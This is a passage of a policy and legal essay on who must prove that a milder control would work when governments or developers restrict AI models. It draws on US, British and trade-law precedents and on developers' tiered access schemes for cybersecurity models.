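Section 401 bars courts from reviewing whether an agency complied with section 205. A judge can order an agency to write a missing statement of a rule's costs and benefits, but cannot block the rule because the statement is missing or inadequate. However, a court can consider the statement as evidence if somebody challenges the rule under another law, usually the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions.

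The Supreme Court applied that standard in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), after an agency scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency lost partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency that withdrew an AI model without considering an identity check could lose for the same reason. But a court would require the agency only to consider the check and explain its decision, so it could still withdraw the model if it gave better reasons.

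The third federal text, the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), deals specifically with AI. Signed by President Trump in December 2025, it makes it US policy to maintain the country's dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. This phrase resembles a least-burden duty but omits the essential requirement that the framework reach a given level of protection. The order lists aims such as protecting children and safeguarding communities, but it sets no acceptable level of risk, and without one the least burdensome option is to have no framework.

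The order binds federal officials, but it targets states. It directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and to deny some broadband funding to the states that have them. It also created a Justice Department task force to sue states. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported that the task force would argue that state laws interfere with interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulations or are otherwise illegal. Being burdensome does not by itself make a state law illegal, and the order gives nobody a right to sue. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* adds that creating the task force does not in itself displace any state law.

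Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, and judges may consider whether a milder law would have worked as well. The AI developer xAI made this argument in April 2026 against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. Colorado had repealed the law by July, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

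### When code and model weights count as speech

The First Amendment gives people a stronger claim because courts enforce it against every level of US government. But it protects speech, so a challenger must first show that a limit on software is a limit on speech.

The best-known case is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but federal export rules required a licence to post its source code online, where foreigners could read it. Two of three appeals judges held that the source code was speech, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to one another. They struck down the licensing scheme because officials could refuse a licence at will, had no firm deadline for deciding, and faced no proper court review.

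*Bernstein* gives limited support to people who oppose restrictions on publishing model weights, though they often cite it. The judges confined their decision to source code, which people can read. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the panel ruled.

Another appeals court gave code less protection in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The judges accepted that code is speech, even in the form that normally only machines read. But they held that the law targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed, so they applied the looser standard from *Ward* and upheld an order against posting the program.

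Model weights are long lists of numbers. Researchers study them, but nobody reads them the way a cryptographer reads source code. If judges followed *Corley*, they would probably treat a ban on publishing the weights of a model that can break into computer networks as a limit on what software does. The government would then have to show that the ban served an important interest and was not substantially broader than necessary.

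A ban on AI models that help people make viruses is harder to classify. A DVD program works without anybody understanding it, but these models help by explaining the steps to a person. A developer could argue that the ban targets the content of a model's answers, in which case the government would normally have to use the least restrictive means. The government might still win, as it did in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court applied a more demanding standard than the one in *Ward* to a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, but upheld the ban, largely because it deferred to the government's judgment about national security.

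A rule that required official approval before anyone released model weights would be closest to the scheme in *Bernstein*. Its drafters would need to include clear criteria, a short deadline and quick access to a court, even if the rule were the least burdensome option.

Courts have also begun to receive claims about model output. In the Colorado case, xAI argued that the law would force it to redesign, retrain or constrain its model Grok, which would change what Grok expresses. The company is also suing over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, and Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the Justice Department supported the company in August. No US appeals court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech.

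### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) goes further than the First Amendment by protecting the use of computers whether or not it counts as speech. The Act requires government limits on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Those resources include hardware, software, services and machine learning, so the Act covers AI models.

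The standard is stricter than the phrase "narrowly tailored" suggests. Under the Act, an interest is compelling only if it is extremely important to public safety or welfare and "cannot be achieved through less restrictive means". A rule that would pass under *Ward* because it was not much broader than needed could therefore fail in Montana if a less restrictive one would work.

The Act binds the state, its counties and its cities, but does not affect federal law. It may constrain the state legislature less than it appears to, because a legislature can normally override its own earlier statutes. A later law restricting a particular model would prevail unless a court found that it violated the state constitution. Montana's lawmakers tried to strengthen the Act by declaring that the constitution's protections for property and free expression include a right to compute, but courts ultimately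 decide what the constitution means. No published decision appears to have applied the Act so far.

Montana's law creates one new duty of care, which requires an organisation that lets an AI system control a critical infrastructure facility to write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take into account a recognised standard, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but the organisation doesn't have to write it until after the system is in use. The Mackinac Center, a think tank that supports these laws, writes in *Right to compute moves forward in other states* that Montana's law also requires a shutdown mechanism and an annual review. The enacted text contains neither, because legislators replaced a proposed shutdown requirement with the risk policy.

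Legislators elsewhere have introduced similar bills. The Mackinac Center lists Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* adds South Dakota and reports that a bill in Idaho failed in committee. Montana still had the only such law in force when ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* urged New Hampshire to become the second state. Some New Hampshire legislators also want to put the right in the state constitution, where a later legislature could not override it with an ordinary law.

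### A state limit on a model that could help make a virus

Suppose tests showed that a new model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, and Montana's health department required a permit for anyone in the state to use it. The Act would clearly protect a vaccine researcher who ran a downloaded copy on her own computer. A subscriber who used the model through the developer's website would have a weaker claim. The Act covers restrictions on use by a resource's "owner or invitees", so he would have to argue that he was the developer's invitee.

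The department could easily show a compelling interest. Preventing a pandemic is not among the Act's examples, which include fraud and harmful deepfakes, but the list is not exhaustive. It would be harder to show that nothing milder would work, and whether the department could do so would depend on how people got the model.

If the developer kept the weights and offered the model only as an online service, it could block dangerous virology questions and exempt vetted biologists. Everyone else would remain free to use the model, so the permit rule would fail if the filter reached the department's level of protection. If the weights were public, users could remove the filter, and the department would have a much stronger case. Its opponents would then propose checking orders for synthetic DNA, which burdens no AI user. In response, the department would have to show that too many suppliers would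 fill orders without checking them.

Even then, the rule might not be "demonstrably necessary", because only about one in 300 people in the United States lives in Montana. If potential attackers in the United States were spread evenly across the population, the rule would not affect 299 out of 300 of them, and a virus made in another state could still reach Montana. A national rule would not have this weakness, but the Act does not apply to the federal government. The Act therefore makes it hardest for the state to act against the largest risks, which cross borders, and easier to act against local ones, such as noise from a data centre, where the state can point to a direct benefit.

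### Limits that developers set themselves

If the developer had imposed the same permit rule, the vaccine researcher would have no claim under Montana's Act, which covers only government actions. The First Amendment also restrains only governments. OpenAI does not have to show that its identity check is the least restrictive one that would work, and Anthropic did not have to justify each biology question that its filters blocked. A user who loses access can rely on contract, consumer and anti-discrimination law, but developers write the contracts and usually reserve the right to change or suspend the service.

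Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries, such as social networks, to be "diligent, objective and proportionate" when they enforce their own restrictions. This duty was designed for services that carry other people's content, so it probably does not cover a developer that refuses to let someone use its own model.

US competition law can also require restraint, mainly when companies act together. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported in September on a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. In many such cases, courts ask whether a less restrictive arrangement would have served the same legitimate purpose, which resembles the necessity test. But safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional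 Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would lead to dangerous buildings. A developer that acts alone in restricting a model faces much less legal risk.

One argument for leaving developers this freedom is that they learn about a new danger before anyone else and may need to act within hours. Another is that developers might weaken necessary filters if users could sue over every mistaken refusal. Users can also switch to a competitor, although that helps little when the few companies with the most capable models all restrict the same uses.

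The case is weaker when a developer restricts a model because officials asked it to, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. An informal request is not a regulation under Executive Order 12866, and the company can present the restriction as its own decision. The First Amendment may offer a remedy. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce companies into suppressing speech for them, and it let the association sue a New York official whom it accused of pressing insurers to drop it. A business that the administration kept off the list of approved customers would have to show that its use of the model counted as speech and that the administration had coerced OpenAI. Coercion would be hard to show if OpenAI had agreed willingly.

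## Who must show that a milder control would work

The least-burden duty is easy to apply if everybody knows how well each control works, but they rarely do. Suppose a regulator has decided that stopping 95% of attackers is enough and orders a developer to refuse all requests for attack code. The developer would prefer an identity check, but estimates of how many attackers the check would stop range from 90% to 98%. Under the same duty and with the same evidence, the order is overturned if the regulator has to prove that the check would fall short, but stands if the developer has to prove that it would be good enough.

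Older laws assign this burden of proof differently. American chemicals law puts it mostly on the regulator, British safety law puts it on the business that creates the risk, and world trade law puts it on the country that complains about a restriction.

### The ban on asbestos

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict chemicals that posed an unreasonable risk. It could restrict them only "to the extent necessary" to protect people adequately, "using the least burdensome requirements". Congress also told courts to strike down any such rule that lacked "substantial evidence", a stricter test than the "arbitrary" or "capricious" standard that most agencies face.

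The EPA began work in 1979 on asbestos, a heat-resistant material whose fibres cause lung cancer and other fatal diseases when inhaled. After a panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, the agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products, in three stages ending in 1996. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it gave less weight to lives saved later, at a cost of $450–800 million. On the lower count, each life saved would cost about $3–5.4 million.

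Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the EPA's asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges found from the EPA's estimates for each product that banning some products would cost far more per life saved than the average.

| Product | Lives the ban would save | Cost of the ban | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
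| Paper products | 0.6 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.3 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Cement pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Roof shingles | 0.3 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths that the EPA expected to prevent, and the cost per life saved was much lower for them. The judges said they would have been tempted to uphold that part of the ban if the petitioners had disputed only the figures.

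The court's main objection was that the EPA had compared only two situations, one with no new regulation and one with no asbestos. The agency had considered five versions of the ban, but they differed only in their dates. It had rejected warning labels and stricter workplace rules without calculating how many lives either would save, reasoning that no level of exposure was free of risk. The court replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk. Under that reasoning, an agency also cannot avoid a duty to choose the least burdensome control by refusing to accept any risk.

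The Fifth Circuit then told the EPA that in future it had to start with the least burdensome measure, work out its costs and benefits, and do the same for each stricter one. The agency could ban a product only after showing that every milder measure listed in the Act would leave too much risk. It could not dismiss a milder measure by assuming that the government would enforce it badly. These instructions go further than the least-burden duty itself, which does not require a full account of each measure's costs and benefits.

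The judges also faulted the EPA for ignoring the dangers of substitutes. An engineering study that the agency had commissioned left open whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would be safe in older cars, and one of its authors expected the extra road deaths to outnumber the lives saved. Makers of plastic pipe, the most likely substitute for asbestos pipe, use vinyl chloride, which also causes cancer.

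Another of the court's criticisms matters more for catastrophic risks. The EPA counted only the lives saved over thirteen years, although asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, and then cited lives saved after that as an "unquantified" benefit that justified the cost. The court said that unquantified benefits could tip the balance in a close case but were not a "trump card". The EPA could have avoided this problem by calculating over a longer period. A regulator worried about an AI-assisted pandemic might not have that option, because it might be unable to defend any estimate of the probability. Under the court's approach, it would probably lose unless the benefits it could count nearly justified the restriction on their own.

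A duty to find the least burdensome method need not be this demanding. Three years earlier, another appeals court upheld EPA rules on asbestos in schools even though the agency had not named a single least burdensome response for every hazard, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Safe Bldg. Alliance v. EPA* (1988). The EPA had made those rules under a separate law that also referred to the least burdensome methods. That law covered more than 30,000 schools in very different circumstances and directed the agency to take local conditions into account, according to the opinion on Justia.

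Within a week of the Fifth Circuit's decision, environmentalists were saying it proved the 1976 Act inadequate, according to a headline cited by Nakayama (1992). Rothschild (2024) describes the Act as long considered a dead letter and writes that the EPA stopped using it to seek bans. Congress's audit office later found that the agency had only ever restricted five existing chemicals under this part of the Act, all before the decision. The court did not cause all of this inactivity. It had sent the asbestos rule back for more work, and the EPA chose not to do it, though the amount of work required made that choice more attractive.

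### After Congress removed the phrase

In 2016 Congress deleted the words "least burdensome" and barred the EPA from considering costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, as Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025) explains. The agency soon resumed bans, and in 2019 it stopped consumer sales of paint strippers containing methylene chloride, a solvent whose fumes can kill quickly. That ban survived lawsuits from industry and environmental groups, according to Reuters' *2nd Circ. denies challenges to ban on deadly paint remover*.

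In 2024 the EPA banned several uses of chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still used in the United States. In June 2025, under a new administration, it told a court that it would examine whether the ban went "beyond what is necessary" (The Independent, *EPA will revisit Biden-era ban on the last type of asbestos*, 2025). It dropped that plan within weeks (Mondaq, *EPA Withdraws Motion To Hold Asbestos Case In Abeyance*), and by June 2026 its lawyers were defending the rule. Industry lawyers argued that the rule went too far, while unions and health groups argued that it did not go far enough (Borst, *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*, 2026). On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed both sets of challenges because none of the groups had proved that the rule harmed it or its members. The rule remains in force, but the judges did not decide whether it was lawful (National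 Law Review, *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*).

The EPA still had to consider milder measures after Congress deleted the phrase. In September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit struck down a broader rule on methylene chloride that banned 40 uses and set strict conditions on 13 others. National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA* calls this the first time since 2016 that a federal court has substantively interpreted the Act's rules on existing chemicals. The judges relied on the words "to the extent necessary", which Congress had kept. According to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*, they found that the EPA had not sufficiently considered alternatives to a ban, though they did not revive the "least burdensome" standard. They acknowledged that they did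 not need to decide this point, so other courts may give it less weight.

The EPA had also assumed that workers wore no protective equipment, and the court held that the agency must consider the equipment they use. A regulator that judged an AI model's danger only from tests with the filters switched off would face the same objection.

The Act treats new chemicals and significant new uses differently from existing ones. In a case about Inhance, a company that treats plastic containers with fluorine, the Fifth Circuit (2024) explained that the EPA can find too little evidence to assess a new use. The agency must then prohibit or limit the use, according to Coastal Review's *Court halts EPA orders for company to stop PFAS byproduct* (2024). Missing evidence therefore counts against the company if the use is new, but otherwise against the agency. Inhance won because it had used its process for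 decades. An AI law built this way would have to define when a model stops being new, because a developer that resisted a restriction until then would no longer have to prove anything.

### Gross disproportion in British safety law

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The leading interpretation comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when an unsupported part of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith held that the mine's owner had to compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out a precaution only by showing that these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Coal Board lost because it had not shown this for the road where the miner died.

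The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applies the same burden in criminal trials. Once prosecutors have shown that an employer's work exposed people to a material risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The Court of Appeal upheld this rule in *R v. Davies* (2002), partly because an employer knows what precautions it took and what others were available.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator, has never fixed a single figure for gross disproportion. Its guidance starts from factors that it proposed at the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. These are up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. (Above certain numerical limits, the HSE will not normally tolerate a risk whatever it would cost to reduce it.)

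Suppose Britain applied this standard to an AI developer. The developer's model has a 1 in 200 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 20 people, and a stronger identity check would cut the chance to 1 in 1,000. With an invented cost for the check of £400,000 a year, and £2 million for each death prevented, which is close to the figure British officials use, the sum is:

- **Deaths prevented per year:** 20 × (0.005 − 0.001) = 0.08
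- **Value of preventing them:** 0.08 × £2 million = £160,000
- **Most the developer must spend, with a factor of 3:** 3 × £160,000 = £480,000

The check would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis because it costs £400,000 and is worth £160,000, but British law would require it. The factor also protects against the developer underestimating the risk, since the check would be worth its cost if the true risk were two and a half times the estimate.

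Withdrawing the model would remove the remaining 1 in 1,000 chance, a benefit worth 20 × 0.001 × £2 million = £40,000 a year. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would not have to give up a product that earned it £50 million. But if the attack could kill a million people, the same calculation gives £2 billion a year, and the developer would have to withdraw the model even without a disproportion factor. At that scale, the factor matters much less than the estimated probability, which the developer would have to defend.

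### Alternatives in trade law

The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures (the SPS Agreement) covers import restrictions that protect people, animals and plants from diseases, pests and unsafe food. It does not apply to AI models. Each country chooses its own level of protection, and Article 5.6 forbids measures that restrict trade more than that level requires. A country that challenges a measure must identify an alternative that is reasonably available, achieves the chosen level and restricts trade significantly less.

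Japan benefited from this rule in a dispute over fruit. Japan required American exporters to prove separately for each variety of apple, cherry and other fruit that their fumigation killed codling moths. Experts advising the WTO panel suggested a milder test based on how much of the fumigant each variety absorbed, and the panel relied on that suggestion to rule against Japan. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body reversed this finding because the United States had never argued for that test. Japan still lost because another article requires sufficient scientific evidence for the restriction itself.

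A country can also define its level of protection so that a complainant will struggle to prove an alternative meets it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, South Korea banned some Japanese fish and demanded extra tests on other food. Japan proposed testing for radioactive caesium alone, and a panel agreed that this would keep consumers below Korea's limit of 1 millisievert of radiation a year. In 2019 the Appellate Body overturned that finding because the panel had not properly considered Korea's two other aims, which were to keep radioactivity in food at the level found in the ordinary environment and as low as reasonably achievable. Under a similar rule, a government restricting AI models could set one numerical limit and two vague aims, and developers would struggle to prove that any alternative met all three.

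### What each rule would mean for AI models

Developers hold most of the evidence about milder controls. They know which requests their filters block, how often testers get past them and which customers have passed identity checks. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter, outsiders could not independently check whether it was still as safe.

Under the asbestos rule, a regulator would have to estimate the risk left by every filter, identity check and vetting scheme before it could withdraw a model, and the developer would have little reason to help. The EPA spent ten years preparing its asbestos ban, while Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five months after Fable 5. By the time the regulator had finished its estimates, the model and its filters would probably have changed, and the regulator would have to start again. Officials might also avoid formal orders and ask developers for voluntary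 limits, which require no proof, as the Trump administration did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The British rule would produce evidence much faster, because the developer would have to justify its controls for each new model or add stronger ones. But it measures users' losses poorly, because Asquith weighed the risk against the mine owner's sacrifice, and a developer that refuses requests from a hospital's security team may sacrifice very little. Many developers would find it easier to refuse more requests than to defend a narrower filter in court. Users would still need a separate duty to limit the burden on them.

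A rule like Article 5.6 would let a government act quickly. A developer could challenge the restriction with its own data on a milder control, but a hospital or a small software company would have no such data. If the developer did not sue, perhaps to stay on good terms with the government, the restriction would probably survive even if an identity check would have worked just as well.

### The case for putting the burden on the regulator

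Officials have reasons to restrict too much. They take the blame for a disaster, but rarely for the repairs that defenders could not make because a model refused to help. The judges in the asbestos case worried about a similar mistake when they asked whether worse brakes would kill more people than asbestos did. A regulator that has to examine the alternatives first is more likely to notice such harms.

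Putting the burden of proof on the regulator also limits abuse. A government that has to prove nothing can suspend the model of a company it dislikes and cite a danger that nobody can disprove. Developers cannot prove that a model is safe against every attacker, because failed attempts to get past a filter do not rule out a cleverer one. Large companies could pay for extensive tests, but a university group that wanted to publish a small model's weights might have to give up. Putting the burden on developers could therefore protect established companies from competition, much as the Bavarian rule on pharmacies did.

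### The case for putting the burden on the developer

If the regulator must prove danger, a developer can gain by not looking for it. Rothschild notes that the vast majority of the chemicals covered by the 1976 Act have never been tested for safety. The Fourth Circuit (2024) said that Congress wanted manufacturers to supply the missing information. But the EPA could require tests on the basis of risk only after finding that a chemical may pose an unreasonable risk, so it needed some evidence of danger before it could order a company to look for more. An AI developer that had to justify its controls would have a reason to test for danger, although it would also choose which tests to run and how to describe the results.

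The other argument is that the two possible mistakes may not be equally bad. In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan used decision theory to work out how much proof a court should demand. Applied here, let q be the probability that the milder control is inadequate, L the expected loss from relying on it if it is, and B the burden of a strict control that turns out to be unnecessary. The strict control is the better choice if

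q × L > (1 − q) × B, or equivalently q > B / (B + L).

If L and B are equal, a regulator should have to show that the milder control is more likely than not to be inadequate. If B is $10 million and L is $990 million, the regulator should only have to show that the probability of inadequacy is above 1%. Irreversible harm makes L larger, so the argument is strongest when a developer wants to publish a model's weights. A government that suspends a model by mistake can restore access the following week, but the harm from an attack that defenders could have used the model to stop in the meantime may also be irreversible.

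The formula causes a problem when L is enormous. If the loss is $10 trillion, a probability of about one in a million would justify the same $10 million restriction, and hardly anyone can prove that a danger is less likely than that. A developer with the burden of proof would lose whenever somebody could describe a large enough disaster. To avoid this, the regulator needs to produce some evidence of danger before the developer has to answer.

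That first step does not require proof that harm will occur. In August 2026 a federal appeals court considered a hazardous waste cleanup law that covers substances whose release "may" cause harm. The court refused to require the EPA to show that harm would follow, saying this would "legislatively paralyze" the law, according to Stinson's *Unanimous DC Circuit Ruling Keeps PFOA and PFOS Forever Chemicals*.

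### Dividing the burden

A law can assign different questions to different parties. The Fifth Circuit did this even in the asbestos case. The EPA did not have to seek out and test every substitute, but it had to respond once a manufacturer produced credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous. For AI models, a law could require the regulator to show a credible danger, and then require the developer to disclose how well its filters and identity checks work. The regulator would have to explain why any milder control that the developer or a user proposed was not good enough. Drafters of emergency powers, such as those in the FRONTIER Act, have to decide how to divide these questions.

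The burden can also change over time. Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement allows a country to restrict imports provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but the country must seek better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable period. An AI regulator could similarly suspend a model for a few weeks on limited evidence while the developer handed over its test results. To keep the suspension in place after that, the regulator would have to prove that no milder control achieved its level of protection. By then it would have the developer's evidence and would have had time to examine the alternatives. If the developer withheld the results, the suspension could continue until the developer produced them.

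## Comparing AI controls by burden and effectiveness

AI controls are much harder to rank by burden and effectiveness than the options for the cracked bridge, which engineers could compare using load tests and traffic counts. Developers have published a lot about who may use their models and on what terms, but much less about how much harm each arrangement prevents.

### Misuse prevented and legitimate use lost

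In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) ask when society should restrict AI models and when it should deal with misuse in other ways. They divide misuse into stages in which someone obtains the means, carries out the misuse and causes harm, and others respond. Society usually acts at the later stages, for example by prosecuting fraud, because by then people can see what someone did. A developer that sees only a question about breaking into a network can't tell whether it came from an attacker or from the network's own security team. Access restrictions apply at the first stage, so they tend to stop legitimate users too, a problem Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

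They favour early restrictions when later measures are too weak, the possible harm is large and the restriction leaves most legitimate use alone. (They call these "capability restrictions", a phrase that in their usage also covers limits on who may use a model.)

Two of their cases show how much the last condition matters. In 2021 two researchers used a drug-discovery program to list more than 40,000 toxic molecules in a few hours on an old laptop. Defending people against a chemical attack is difficult, and punishment comes too late for the victims. Anderljung and Hazell would therefore offer such programs only through the developer's own service, where the developer could filter out the most toxic results and approve exceptions for researchers working on countermeasures. Fraudulent emails tailored to one victim are harder to filter because they look much like marketing. For these, Anderljung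 and Hazell prefer logging suspicious requests and investigating users who make many of them. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), a journal version of the paper, keeps the three conditions and adds the screening of synthetic DNA orders as an example of a control outside AI.

The tradeoff can be expressed as a score. In slightly simplified form, it is:

score = (harm from all misuse / value of all legitimate use) × (share of misuse stopped / share of legitimate use lost)

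A restriction scores above 1 if the harm it prevents is greater than the value it destroys. Suppose attackers send one request for attack code for every 100 that defenders send, and the average attack does 50 times as much harm as the average defender's request does good. The first fraction is then 50/100, or 0.5. The table compares four controls, again with invented figures.

| Control | Misuse stopped | Legitimate use lost | Score |
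|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 100% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Broad filter | 90% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Identity check | 85% | 5% | 8.5 |
| Very narrow filter | 10% | 0.1% | 50 |

Refusing everyone does more harm than good here, while a better-targeted restriction is worthwhile even though it stops fewer attackers. But we can't use the score to choose a control for a given level of protection, because the very narrow filter has by far the best score and lets nine in ten attackers through.

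Outsiders rarely see both percentages needed to calculate such a score. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests about computer security, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), but the warning didn't include a rate. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic published how far blocks had fallen but said that protection was as good as before without giving a figure.

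Developers have a reason to keep some information about their controls private. Anderljung and Hazell point out that controls often work best when people don't know the details, just as speed cameras work less well once drivers know where they are. A developer could still publish its filter's error rates without explaining how the filter works.

### Graded access in 2026

Developers have improved targeting mainly by sorting their users. Project Glasswing started with large companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By June 2026 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected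 hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such tools. After the expansion in June, about 200 organisations had access, at most about a thousandth of that number.

In the same post, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough to release such a model to everyone, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. It said that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. When it released Fable 5 a week later, it accepted an imprecise filter to get a strong one, and the imprecision burdened defenders outside Glasswing.

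Anthropic then found a way to help some of those defenders without giving them the model. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't give the model other instructions, so a malicious customer has much less chance to steer it towards an attack. This burden is light for a company that only wants its code repaired, but heavier for a researcher who needs to ask questions of her own.

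By autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had formal tiers for security work. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's guide to its scheme, Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with paid accounts | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real |
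| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some older models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to some specialised ones |

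As OpenAI's models have improved, the same credential has given users less access. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for computer security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines this as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced security features. By late November, Daybreak Blue users could get fewer refusals on Astra only if their organisation also had Red approval. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, users needed Red itself, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber required a separate approval as well.

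For a large security firm, these tiers are easy to rank by burden. Each higher tier requires more proof and tighter security. Anthropic aims to review applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though demand has made Red Team reviews take longer. It sets no target for Specialized Access.

Other applicants would rank the tiers differently. An independent researcher who writes attack code for a living can't apply for Red Team Access, however good her record. Anthropic also considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel it to share its access, so a firm may lose out because of its country's laws. The German court in the pharmacy case would have put both conditions in its harshest class, because the applicant can do little about them. Restricting access also creates a commercial burden. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI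 are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that developers now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools, and a firm without approval may lose customers to a rival that has it.

A least-burden duty also needs a stated level of protection, and developers seldom state one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve AI companies' documents on how they manage catastrophic risks. All twelve scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The scores cover only these documents, so some companies may have clearer limits in private. But outsiders can't check whether a tier is the mildest that reaches the required level of protection if nobody has published that level.

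### A proposal for three tiers

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, take over from developers the job of sorting models into three access tiers. The lowest tier contains models for learning, which anyone could download and use anonymously. The middle tier is for research and development, with registration and identity checks that tighten as models become more capable. The top tier contains the most capable models, which only vetted organisations could use and whose weights nobody could download.

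A model goes into the highest tier indicated by any of four factors: its capability, how independently it can act, how much damage it could do in its field, and its declared purpose and safety record. A developer therefore can't move a powerful model down by calling it educational. Within these tiers, Toh and Jain define the broadest access a model may have as:

B = max{X : R(C, A, D, K(X, S)) ≤ R_max}

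X is the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for unrestricted downloads. R is the expected risk, which depends on capability (C), autonomy (A), the field of use (D) and the strength of the remaining controls (K). K falls as access widens and rises with demonstrated safety (S). R_max is the risk the public body tolerates. The formula gives the widest access that keeps R within R_max, so it amounts to a least-burden duty if broader access always means less burden.

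The paper doesn't measure R or K, and it labels its curves "illustrative, not measured". Its empirical support comes from earlier studies in which other researchers removed the safety training from downloadable models, in one case for less than $200 of computing. Those studies are good evidence for keeping the weights of dangerous models private, but they don't show that three tiers work better than two or five, or that the middle tier's identity checks would stop many attackers.

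The paper also compares its tiers only with the unrestricted release of weights. The Fifth Circuit faulted the EPA's asbestos ban for a similarly limited comparison. It would be more useful to compare the proposed tiers with the filters and vetting that developers already use. Toh and Jain acknowledge that weights leak, that developers in some countries will publish theirs anyway, and that restricting the most capable models concentrates power.

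### An invented choice between four controls

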